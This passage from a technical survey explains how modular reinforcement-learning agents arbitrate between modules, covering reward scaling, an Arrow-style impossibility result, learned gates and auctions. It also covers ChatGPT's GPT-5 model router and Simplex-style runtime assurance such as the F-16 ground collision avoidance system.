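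The same difference determines how much engineers overseeing the agent can learn from the modules' stored scores. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) uses such separate scores to explain why an agent preferred one action to another. For the delivery robot, driving on beats the detour because it scores 4 more for delivery, 1 less for recharging and 2 less for safety. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues) uses separate estimates to help designers find out why an agent isn't learning properly.

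Such a record is only as accurate as the scores in it. In the three-item trap, even a complete log of the Q-learning scores would show each module predicting 0.81 from staying put, only a little less than from its best option. An engineer reading the log would see no sign that the modules were in conflict or that all three predictions were false.

### Whose units?

Even with perfect predictions, a sum makes sense only if the modules use the same units. A module's designer can multiply all its rewards by two without changing its behaviour when it acts alone, because every Q-value doubles and the order of the actions stays the same. In a sum, the change matters a great deal. Doubling the recharge scores in the delivery robot's table has this effect:

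| Action | Deliver | Recharge | Safety | Original sum | Sum with recharge doubled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drive on | 10 | 0 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| Detour | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Dock | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

The robot now docks instead of driving on, as it would with any multiplier above 4/3. Testing the recharge module alone would not reveal the change, because the module still scores docking above the detour and the detour above driving on. Adding the same amount to all of a module's scores does not affect the robot's choice, because it raises every total equally.

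In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017), a wolf stands in a row between a rabbit and some food. One module scores the rabbit's moves for finding food and another scores them for avoiding the wolf. A similar change is fatal to the rabbit here, when Simpkins multiplies the food module's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written that module.

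| Move | Food | Wolf | Sum | Food × 10 | New sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left, away from the wolf | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.57 | 6.2 | 7.15 |
| Right, towards the wolf | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 7.60 |

The rabbit used to move left, and now it moves right and gets eaten. (Simpkins prints 0.72 instead of 0.62 for one of the original scores, but his formula gives 0.62, and the rabbit's choice is the same either way.)

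This problem went unnoticed for years because, as Simpkins and Isbell observe, a single team wrote all the modules in each earlier project and could choose rewards that worked together. An engineer who wants to combine a navigation module from one supplier with a battery module from another can't assume that their rewards will work together.

### An impossibility result

It would be convenient to have an arbiter that worked with any modules, whatever their units. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that no arbiter can do this and also meet four other reasonable requirements. They treated the agent as a small society whose members, the modules, vote on its next action. Simpkins and Isbell set out the five conditions:

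- **Universality:** the arbiter can handle any possible set of modules.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers action A, the arbiter selects A.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** preferences between A and B do not depend on whether some other action C is available.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying any module's Q-values does not affect the arbiter's choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no module gets its way all the time.

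If the agent has at least three actions, no arbiter satisfies all five. The result rests on Arrow's theorem about elections. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* summarises the theorem as showing that no perfect voting rule exists for three or more alternatives.

The reason for the clash is easiest to see if the arbiter can rely on neither a module's units nor its zero point. Then scores of 10 and 6 mean no more than scores of 2 and 1. When the arbiter compares two actions, all it can use is which of them each module ranks higher. Universality means it must cope with any set of rankings, including this one:

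| Module | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Drive on | Detour | Dock |
| Recharge | Dock | Drive on | Detour |
| Safety | Detour | Dock | Drive on |

Two of the three modules prefer driving on over taking the detour, two prefer the detour over docking, and two prefer docking over driving on, so majority voting produces a cycle. To rank the actions consistently without ties, the arbiter has to side with one module against the other two on at least one pair of actions.

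This exception extends to every pair of actions. Suppose the arbiter follows the deliver module on driving on versus the detour, even when both other modules prefer the opposite. Consider a case where the deliver module ranks driving on first, the detour second and docking third, while the other two rank the detour above both alternatives. The arbiter ranks driving on above the detour, by assumption, and the detour above docking, because all three modules do. It must therefore rank driving on above docking, whatever the other two modules' preferences between those actions. By independence, the same holds in every other case where the deliver module prefers driving on to docking. Repeating the argument with other pairs shows that the deliver module decides all of them, which makes it a dictator.

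### How far the result reaches

An arbiter can avoid the result by giving up any one of the conditions, and scale invariance is often the easiest to drop. If a designer can justify a common scale, adding the scores satisfies the other four. The delivery company might measure everything in euros, so that a completed delivery earns 10 and the safety score of −2 represents a one-in-a-million risk of an injury whose cost the company puts at 2 million. Doubling the recharge module's scores would then misstate the cost of a flat battery rather than just change the units, and the arbiter should respond to it.

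A common scale is hard to justify when many people would reject the company's price for an injury. Bhat and colleagues distinguish modules that share one goal from modules whose goals may conflict, and argue that the second kind describes real problems better. Q-decomposition works with parts of a single reward, so the task already provides a common scale. Safety systems can sometimes use one too, such as the scale of consequences in NASA's EVAA aircraft software.

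Rescaling each module's scores to run from 0 to 1 breaks independence, even though it seems to provide a common scale automatically. With the delivery robot's original scores, the rescaled totals are 1 for driving on, about 1.77 for the detour and 2 for docking, so the robot docks. A fourth option could be to wait on the pavement until the battery is flat, which scores 0 for delivery and safety and −14 for recharging. No sensible arbiter would choose this option, but adding it bunches the recharge module's other scores near the top of their new range. The totals become 1.7 for driving on, 2.35 for the detour, 2 for docking and 1 for waiting, so the robot now takes the detour.

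Voting by rank has a similar weakness. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) adapts several voting methods to reinforcement learning, including the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. These methods don't require a common scale for the voters' rewards, but under a Borda count, adding or removing a losing option can still change the winner.

If the arbiter multiplies the modules' scores instead of adding them, doubling one module's scores doubles every product, so the winner stays the same. But this method lacks universality, because it works only if all the scores are positive and zero has a real meaning. On the delivery robot's table, each action has at least one score of 0, so all three products are 0 and the arbiter can't rank the actions.

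A strict ranking of modules gives up non-dictatorship, since the top module's preference, when it has one, always decides the action. The arbiter never compares scores across modules, so the units of those scores no longer matter. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines such a ranking with learned scores. Its method learns each subtask's values under the arbiter's real policy, which avoids the illusion of control, and can use experience gathered under other policies to do so.

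Bhat and colleagues instead propose treating arbitration as scheduling. The arbiter decides which module controls the agent at a given time, much as an operating system shares a processor among programs. It follows trade-offs that the designer specifies explicitly, so it doesn't have to infer them from the size of the modules' scores. The arbiter is in effect a "benevolent dictator", a special module with authority over the others. In 2006 they left open how such an arbiter would make its choices.

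### Arbiters with their own reward

Simpkins and Isbell filled that gap with Arbi-Q, an arbiter that learns by reinforcement. At each step, the arbiter's action is to select a module. The agent then takes that module's preferred action, and all the modules learn from the result. The designer gives the arbiter a separate reward that represents the purpose of the whole agent. The arbiter does not receive the modules' Q-values, so their units cannot affect it directly.

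Simpkins and Isbell tested it on a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be in any of 25 squares, which makes 15,625 combinations. The food module received 1 for a meal and −0.1 for every other step. The wolf module received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. The arbiter's reward, which was also the experiment's score, was 1 for a meal, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. They paused training 100 times to measure the average score over 1,000 episodes, and repeated the experiment with the wolf module's rewards multiplied by ten.

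The change lowered the score GM-Sarsa eventually reached, but not Arbi-Q's. Arbi-Q also did equally well whether its modules used Sarsa or Q-learning. This makes sense, because an inflated estimate of future reward does no harm if the arbiter uses only the action each module ranks highest. The results appear as learning curves without final scores, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

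The designer still has to compare the modules' goals, but does so in the arbiter's reward, where the comparison is at least visible. Here, a meal scores 0.5 more than an ordinary step and being eaten scores 0.5 less, so one meal makes up for one death. That may be reasonable in a game where the rabbit reappears elsewhere after the wolf eats it, but using the same numbers for a delivery robot would be a serious safety decision.

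Arbi-Q has two other drawbacks. First, its arbiter must observe everything its reward depends on, which can bring back the large number of situations that modules were supposed to avoid. In the rabbit's world, an arbiter that observes everything needs a table of 31,250 entries, still half of the 62,500 that a single learner needs. Second, the agent can only take an action that at least one module ranks first. With the delivery robot's original scores, Arbi-Q could choose the detour only by selecting the safety module, and only if that module broke its tie between the detour and the dock in favour of the detour.

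Gupta and colleagues' method, GRACIAS, allows compromises again. Its arbiter gives each module a weight between 0 and 1, depending on the situation. It multiplies each module's scores by that module's weight, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the largest total. The arbiter learns the weights from a reward for the agent's overall performance, so if one module's scores are ten times too large, it can learn to give that module a small weight.

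The modules still use Q-learning, so the illusion of control remains, but the weights can correct for it. In the three-item trap, suppose the arbiter halves the weights of the east and west modules. Moving north now totals 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629 and staying put totals 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, so the agent moves north. Gupta and colleagues show that the whole system should settle if the arbiter learns much more slowly than the modules, though it may settle on a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

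Experiments compared GRACIAS with a plain sum of Q-learning modules, a single deep network and Arbi-Q on a racetrack, a rabbit's world and the Atari game Qbert, with five training runs for each method. When the modules had mismatched reward scales, the plain sum settled on poor policies in all three environments. Arbi-Q learned slowly and also ended up with poor policies. GRACIAS learned fastest and did well in all three, and the single network reached similar results later.

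Some of this comparison favours GRACIAS by design. Gupta and colleagues tried several sets of mismatched rewards and picked ones on which the plain sum did badly. The sum also used Q-learning, although Sarsa would have been stronger. In a second comparison, they used rewards that suited the plain sum, and it performed well on the racetrack and in the rabbit's world. This suggests that the mismatched scales caused most of its trouble there. It still failed on Qbert. Gupta and colleagues think this is because each module's importance changes during the game, and a plain sum cannot adjust for that.

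Arbi-Q's poor results are harder to reconcile with those of Simpkins and Isbell, who found that it matched GM-Sarsa. Learning time explains part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues point out that the original learning curves have different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q took orders of magnitude longer to learn. In their own version of the rabbit's world, the predator is almost always close behind, so the rabbit can die if the food module has full control for even a few steps. If the predator module stays in control, the rabbit never eats.

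GRACIAS can also use modules that someone else has already trained, and it learned faster with them. This comes closest to the original goal of combining separately built parts without rewriting their rewards. But the learned weights can hide conflicts between modules. If the arbiter gives the safety module a weight of 0.01, a strongly negative score of −100 from that module subtracts only 1 from the total. The safety module's designer didn't choose that weight, and the designer of the overall reward may not know about it.

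## Learned gates: policies that bid and routers between language models

The arbiter in GRACIAS is a learned gate, meaning that it learns which module should act or how much weight each should get. The simplest learned gate dates from 1991, when Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the mixture of experts. Several networks, called experts, receive the same input *x*, and the gate blends their outputs:

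*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is its weight. The gate computes a raw score *h*ᵢ for each expert and turns the scores into weights with a formula called the softmax:

*g*ᵢ = exp(*h*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*h*ⱼ)

A softmax converts the experts' raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1. With two experts and raw scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first expert proposes steering 10 degrees left and the second 10 degrees right, the weighted average is about 7.6 degrees left.

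In the simplest version, training compares the blend *y* with the correct output and adjusts the raw scores to reduce the error. If the correct angle was 10 degrees left, the first expert's score goes up and the second's goes down. The gate learns only from the final result, and the formula doesn't depend on each expert's purpose.

Many large language models now contain gates like this. For each word or piece of a word, a gate activates only a few of many expert networks, which saves computation. But training adjusts the gate and the experts together to reduce a single prediction error, so the experts, like the insect-inspired controllers, are not separately optimized modules.

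### Bidding what a module would lose

A gate that learns from the final result needs someone to define a good result for the whole agent. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, proposed a way to choose between modules without that definition. Each Q-learning module attaches a number, *W*, to its preferred action, which estimates how much reward the module would lose if the agent took another module's action instead. The arbiter carries out the action with the highest *W*.

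In the delivery robot's table, the deliver module would lose 10 if the robot docked. If the robot drove on, the recharge module would lose 6 and the safety module would lose 2. The deliver module would lose the most, so it wins and the robot drives on past the pedestrian.

Humphrys describes the aim as minimizing the worst unhappiness, but the rule doesn't achieve that here. With the detour, deliver would lose 4, recharge 5 and safety nothing, so the worst loss would be 5 instead of 6. The rule doesn't settle on the detour because each module measures its loss only against the current winner's action. If safety were winning with the detour, recharge's loss of 5 would displace it, and deliver's loss of 10 would then displace recharge.

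A module learns its *W* by losing. Each time another module wins, it moves *W* towards

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

The first term is the module's prediction for its preferred action *a*. The bracket is the usual Q-learning target, calculated from the results of the winner's action. The module only needs to observe the effects of that action. The winner does not update its own *W*. It loses nothing when its own action is executed, so updates would lower its *W* until it lost the lead, and the competition would never settle.

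If all the modules score the same list of actions, they can calculate their losses directly from their Q-values. In this version, which Humphrys calls Negotiated W-learning, a random module starts as the leader, the module with the largest loss replaces it, and the process repeats until no other module has a larger loss than the leader.

Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, compared several arbiters for a robot in a simulated house. It had to vacuum dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. An overall score gave 5 points for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt, with smaller rewards and penalties for other events.

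| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---:|
| One Q-learner for everything | 6.29 |
| Hand-written ranking: fire, then people, then dirt | 8.61 |
| W-learning, each module seeing only its own inputs | 13.45 |
| A switch that learns from the overall score | 13.64 |
| W-learning, each module seeing everything | 14.87 |
| Highest Q-value wins | 15.31 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.21 |

The hand-written ranking did worse than every method that combined learned modules. Humphrys explains that the best behaviour in this house does not follow a strict hierarchy, because the robot can often make progress on one goal on the way to another.

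The comparison between the bidding methods and the learned switch is less reliable, because Humphrys ran a search to tune the rewards for the bidding methods but ran no such search for the switch. A module with larger rewards submits larger bids, so he used a genetic algorithm, which breeds better settings over many generations, to find reward sizes that worked well together. The algorithm judged each combination by the overall score, so somebody had to define that score even though the modules never received it. In the best combination, the reward for identifying a person was 100 times the reward for reaching the plug.

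### An auction in which bids cost something

In W-learning, a formula determines each module's bid. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, let policies learn their bids by trial and error, which makes overbidding possible. Their main example is a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Requests appear and disappear at unpredictable times, and each active request gets its own policy, which is rewarded only for reaching that request's cat.

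At each auction, every policy submits an action and a bid. The highest bidder controls the robot for a fixed number of steps, and then the next auction takes place. A random draw settles ties. Shabadi and Mallik formalize this as a Markov game, in which several learners share a changing environment and each maximizes its own reward. The state of the game consists of the robot's situation, the policy in control and the number of steps left before the next auction. At an auction, a policy that has to pay for its bid receives

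*r*ᵢ − ρ*b*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is its ordinary reward, *b*ᵢ its bid and ρ the price per unit. Under the Winner-Pays rule only the winner pays, and under the All-Pay rule every policy does.

The price keeps policies from always bidding the maximum. When Shabadi and Mallik set it to zero, all the policies overbid and the robot fed fewer cats. When they set it too high, policies stopped competing for control.

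A policy's bid should depend on its control gain, which is the total reward it expects if it wins the auction minus the total it expects if the worst rival for it wins. Control gain resembles Humphrys's *W*, except that the expected totals include the results of later auctions. If the scores in the delivery robot's table stand for these totals, the control gains are 10 for deliver, 6 for recharge and 2 for safety. At a price of 1 per unit, winning with a bid of 7 would leave recharge worse off than losing, but would leave deliver 3 ahead.

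Shabadi and Mallik prove a general version of this for Winner-Pays. In any Nash equilibrium without random bidding, the policy with the largest control gain wins. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no policy could do better by changing only its own. The proof requires that the winner's gain exceed the runner-up's by more than ρ, and that the penalty for the maximum bid be larger than any policy's gain.

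Under All-Pay, the policy with the largest gain doesn't always win. Losing bidders also pay their bids, so a predictable bidder is easy to exploit, and the only equilibrium involves random bids. For the delivery robot, deliver would pick a bid at random between 0 and 6. Recharge would bid 0 in 40 percent of auctions and pick at random from the same range in the rest. Deliver would therefore win 70 percent of auctions, made up of the 40 percent in which recharge bids 0 and half of the other 60 percent.

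The safety module would bid 0 every time, because two other modules have more at stake and any bid it made would probably be wasted. Engineers overseeing the agent can log every bid and see which policy is in control, but they couldn't tell from the log whether the safety module rated driving past the pedestrian as bad, because it would bid 0 either way.

### What the auction achieved

Shabadi and Mallik trained the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that changes a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. The bid is one more output that PPO adjusts, and it can take only a few levels. All the policies train at the same time, so each one learns to bid against rivals that are also improving.

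The shelter is a 30-by-30 grid with eight moving cats, and each cat disappears after 200 steps if the robot hasn't reached it. The score is the number of requests the robot completes minus the number that expire. Shabadi and Mallik also tried two Atari games, Assault and Air-Raid, with a separate policy for each enemy ship. They compared the auctions with a single PPO policy and with deep W-learning, a neural-network version of Humphrys's method. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

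| Method | Cat shelter | Assault | Air-Raid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All-Pay auction | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Winner-Pays auction | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Single policy | −14.2 | 359 | 3,549 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |

The advantage is clearest in the shelter, where the single policy let more requests expire than it completed, even with the best of the three reward designs Shabadi and Mallik tried. The evidence from Air-Raid is weak, because the lead of about 350 points is small compared with the variation between the single policy's runs (a standard deviation of 1,170).

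Some of the advantage probably comes from dividing up the task rather than from the bidding. Each auction policy earned a small reward for moving closer to its own cat. The single policy had no cat of its own, so its designers had to choose its target, either the nearest cat or the one about to disappear. In Assault, the policies received only one frame at a time, and Shabadi and Mallik suspect that this made it hard for the single policy to connect a shot with a later hit. In Air-Raid they provided four frames, and the single policy came much closer to the auction policies' performance. Deep W-learning is a better test of the bidding because it also has a policy for each target. It did badly everywhere, but it uses a different learning algorithm, so the bids may not account for the whole difference.

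The theorems don't explain the shelter results either. The highest possible bid was 6 and the price was 0.1 per unit, so no policy paid more than 0.6. Feeding a cat earned a reward of 50, and losing one brought a penalty of 50. If two cats on opposite sides of the shelter are about to disappear, both policies gain by bidding the maximum, and the random draw decides between them. The proof for Winner-Pays rules this out by assuming that a maximum bid costs more than control is worth.

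The auction makes it easy to add objectives. Shabadi and Mallik trained with eight cats, then added copies of the same policy and got good results with up to 14. This works because the policies are nearly identical. They share one network and differ only in the target they receive as input, so they are closer to copies of one module than to separately built modules, and their rewards are on the same scale. A battery module and a safety module would each bid in its own units, which is the same problem that arises when Q-values are summed. For objectives of different kinds, Shabadi and Mallik suggest a ranking with safety near the top, but leave it to future work.

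Even when policies bid in the same units, an auction can favour one urgent objective over several that matter more in total. Suppose one cat is alone in a corner and its policy would gain 10 from control, while three cats wait in the opposite corner and each of their policies would gain 6. The single policy wins the auction, although going to the three cats would gain 18 in total. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge this weakness and propose letting policies express urgency as a group. An arbiter that adds up scores would choose correctly here, but it could also let small effects on many modules outweigh a permanent loss to one.

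### The router in GPT-5

A learned gate can also choose between whole language models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 combined a fast model that answered most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that quickly chose between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the two models took over.

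OpenAI kept training the router after the launch, using signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness. Unlike the policies in the auction, the two models submitted no bids, so the router had to predict from the conversation alone whether the slower model's answer would be worth the wait.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after GPT-5's launch that its router had failed for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. This made the fault hard for them to diagnose, so they judged GPT-5 by the poor answers they saw.

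Later that month OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. Users could also see which model had written an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button, according to the news site The Decoder.

### Switching for safety

In September 2025 OpenAI also began to use routing for chats that touched on sensitive or emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models mid-chat in these cases (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

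There is a reasonable argument for this, since someone in acute distress is unlikely to open a menu and select the model best suited to the situation. But TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes many paying users who were angry that ChatGPT moved them away from the model they had chosen. The switch was also obvious only to users who asked about it. The Decoder cites a technical review by a user called Lex, in which harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona also triggered the switch. One user's tests can't show how often this happened, but they suggest that the switching extended well beyond emergencies.

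OpenAI at first sent conversations showing signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October 2025 and found that the updated model handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model did. The router then began sending them to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning. A gate's routing rule depends on how the modules compared when the rule was set, so retraining one module can make a correct rule obsolete within weeks.

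### What the router was rewarded for

A router that learns from users' preferences learns when a better answer is worth a longer wait, a tradeoff that neither of its models is responsible for. Suppose people ask about the safe dose of a medicine. The fast model is right 90 times out of 100 and the reasoning model 97 times. Most users can't check the answer, and 60 percent of them prefer the fast model's because it is shorter and comes sooner. A router trained only on preference would send every such question to the fast model, and 10 in 100 answers would be wrong, compared with 3 in 100 if the reasoning model answered them all.

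Adding correctness to the router's reward helps only if it counts for enough. If correctness has weight *w* and preference has weight 1 − *w*, the reasoning model wins when

0.97*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) > 0.9*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*)

This requires *w* to be above about 0.74. OpenAI's system card lists correctness among the signals but does not give their weights. Correctness is also the hardest of the three signals to obtain, because it requires questions with known answers. A user who believes a wrong answer doesn't switch models, so the router's choice would appear as a success in the switching data.

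Whether a router succeeds can depend heavily on the measure used to judge it. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan to its reasoning model. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a brief news summary, reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent in four months, but had hurt the number of daily active users because people preferred speed to quality. If this is accurate, the router may have picked the better answer quite often and still failed on the measure that counted, daily active users.

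Other explanations are possible. OpenAI presented the change as a way to maximize choice, in a note reproduced by the product-information site devicebase. Gizmodo attributed it to cost-cutting in an article titled *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Reasoning models are expensive to run, so a sevenfold rise in their use among free users would have mattered to OpenAI even if those users had all been satisfied.

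### What a routing decision leaves behind

A user can find out which model answered by hovering over the right button or by asking. The name does not explain why the router chose that model or show what the other one would have written. Regenerating the answer with the other model gives some idea, but a single comparison proves little because language models often answer the same prompt differently.

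OpenAI can log far more than users see, including the router's scores for each message. But it usually has no record of how the models would have disagreed, because only the selected model runs. Behaviour trees have the same gap. OpenAI would have to run both models on a sample of real conversations and check the answers to find out how often the fast model is wrong where the reasoning model would have been right.

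### The return to manual choice

OpenAI gradually removed the router from its main products during 2026. In March it moved the automatic mode for paying users into a settings menu (devicebase, *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT*, 2026). In August it merged the fast and reasoning models, as it had said it planned to do in the GPT-5 system card. GPT-5.6 Sol then gave Plus and Pro subscribers both quick and long answers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). Users could set the amount of reasoning for each response with a slider (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026).

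OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking on those two plans on 14 September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. By October, the phrase "think harder" no longer changed the level of thinking there, although OpenAI had used a similar phrase as an example in 2025 to explain the router. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that Business customers still had a setting for automatic thinking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* says that administrators of company and university accounts might also have routing controls, depending on their workspace.

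Two kinds of automatic switching remained for individual subscribers. The first depends on usage. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, a user who exhausts the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, the most capable model, moves automatically to GPT-5.6. The second is switching for safety, which OpenAI kept when it retired the rest. Users now choose a setting to suit the difficulty of a question, but a safety switch overrides that setting.

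## The F-16 ground collision system: switching to a backup controller

Some aircraft and robots use a stricter override than ChatGPT's safety switch. A capable controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine, while the system monitors it and switches to a simpler, trusted controller when danger is close. Engineers call this runtime assurance.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, explains it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

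### The Simplex design

Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, list the parts of a Simplex system:

- The **advanced controller** normally runs the machine. Its designers aim for performance, such as speed or low fuel use, and it may contain bugs or a neural network.
- The **backup controller** does less, but engineers have proved in advance that it keeps the machine safe.
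- The **decision module** is the arbiter. It monitors the state of the machine and switches to the backup controller when danger is imminent. Engineers have to verify this part too.

Only one controller acts at a time, so the design does not gradually correct the advanced controller's commands, unlike the filters in the spacecraft docking case.

A program can check a sorted list before anyone uses it, but a control command is harder to check because its harm may come later. Accelerating for a tenth of a second rarely causes a collision in that time, but it may leave a vehicle going too fast to stop. The decision module therefore has to consider the states a command could lead to. It uses the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe.

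The advanced controller may stay in control if every state the machine could pass through before the next check is safe, and every state it could be in at that check is in the recoverable region.

### Working out when to switch

If a vehicle is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s and its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², its stopping distance is *v*²/2*b* = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, where *v* is the speed and *b* is the braking rate.

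Switching at 10 metres would be too late, because the decision module checks only every 0.1 seconds and the advanced controller may accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks. In that time the vehicle could travel 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 10.40 metres, so the decision module must switch if the wall is less than 11.41 metres away.

With *T* for the time between checks and *a* for the strongest possible acceleration, the general formula is

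*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*

Small changes in the assumptions move the switching point a long way.

| Assumptions | Switching distance |
|---|---:|
| As above | 11.41 m |
| The advanced controller cannot accelerate | 11.00 m |
| The brakes manage only 4 m/s² | 14.02 m |
| The decision module checks every 0.5 seconds | 17.35 m |

The only thing the formula uses about the advanced controller is the strongest acceleration it can command, not how it works. This is the attraction of Simplex, and it raises the question of whether a company could retrain the advanced controller without repeating the proof.

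The guarantee depends on how hard the vehicle can brake. Suppose the decision module uses 11.41 metres, but the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it starts braking at 10.2 m/s with 10.40 metres left and hits the wall at about 4.6 m/s, even though the decision module and the backup controller both worked as designed.

A diving aircraft also has a recoverable region, which can end well above the ground. In April 2018 a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, lost consciousness during a manoeuvre that subjected him to more than eight times the force of gravity. The Air Force investigation named this as the cause of the fatal crash that followed. At that dive angle, no safe recovery was possible below 2,300 feet, according to the investigation report, as quoted in the Pahrump Valley Times. The pilot seems to have regained consciousness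 about a second before impact and tried to pull up.

### Backups that have to switch together

An agent with several advanced controllers may need several backups, and switching only one of them can be dangerous. Phan and colleagues show this with a small rover whose mission planner picks destinations and whose navigator drives to them. When the battery runs low, the planner's backup sends the rover to the last power station it visited. The navigator's backup guarantees that the trip back uses no more energy than the trip out.

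If the rover has used 45 percent of its charge since leaving the station, it needs at most 45 percent to return, so it can safely go a little further. This holds only if the navigator also switches to its backup. The advanced navigator might take a longer route and leave the rover stranded, even if the planner turned it back in time.

A system with *n* pairs of controllers has 2ⁿ possible combinations, or 1,024 for ten pairs. Phan and colleagues avoid analysing them all by giving each component a contract that states the component's assumptions about the others and its guarantees in return. The rover's planner switches at a battery level that engineers derive from the navigator's contract.

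### A pilot in place of the advanced controller

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to a human pilot. The pilot, though not a designed module, fits the role of the advanced controller because a pilot is highly capable but impossible to verify. Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground cause 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

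Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software locates the aircraft using satellite and inertial navigation, and draws a profile of the highest ground ahead. It also keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began. When that path is about to touch the terrain profile, the system starts the recovery. This is a form of the Simplex test, because it checks whether the backup manoeuvre would still work. An aircraft can therefore head straight towards a mountain for some time before the system takes over.

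Chevrons converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds. If the pilot does nothing, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. A conscious pilot can pull harder than the autopilot. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than he would have under the automatic manoeuvre.

Earlier systems used altitude as the trigger, which works badly for a fighter. A rough calculation shows why. In a 5-g pull-up, about 1 g offsets the aircraft's weight and 4 g bends its path. If the aircraft is already upright, the height it loses is roughly

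*v*²(1 − cos θ)/4*g*

where θ is the dive angle and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 m/s, a 30-degree dive costs about 140 metres and a 60-degree dive about 510 metres. A trigger set at 510 metres would interrupt a pilot in the shallow dive nearly four seconds too early. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude and left out the terrain scanning.

### Why preventing the crash comes last

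Auto GCAS has three requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, gives in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must stay in the background during low-level flight, attacks on ground targets, air combat and close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must manoeuvre the aircraft automatically to avoid the ground.

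The system's purpose, avoiding ground collisions, is ranked last because of the F-16's history with warning systems. Engineers had already fitted six different ones, which often annoyed pilots by warning too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. According to Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

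Pilots can also switch off Auto GCAS, so a system that intervenes more readily could save fewer people. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 percent of these fatal crashes. Suppose a more cautious version prevented all of them when it was on, but pilots switched it off on one flight in ten. If crashes were equally likely on every flight, it would prevent only 90 percent. In practice it would probably do worse, because pilots would be most tempted to switch it off for low flying, when they need it most.

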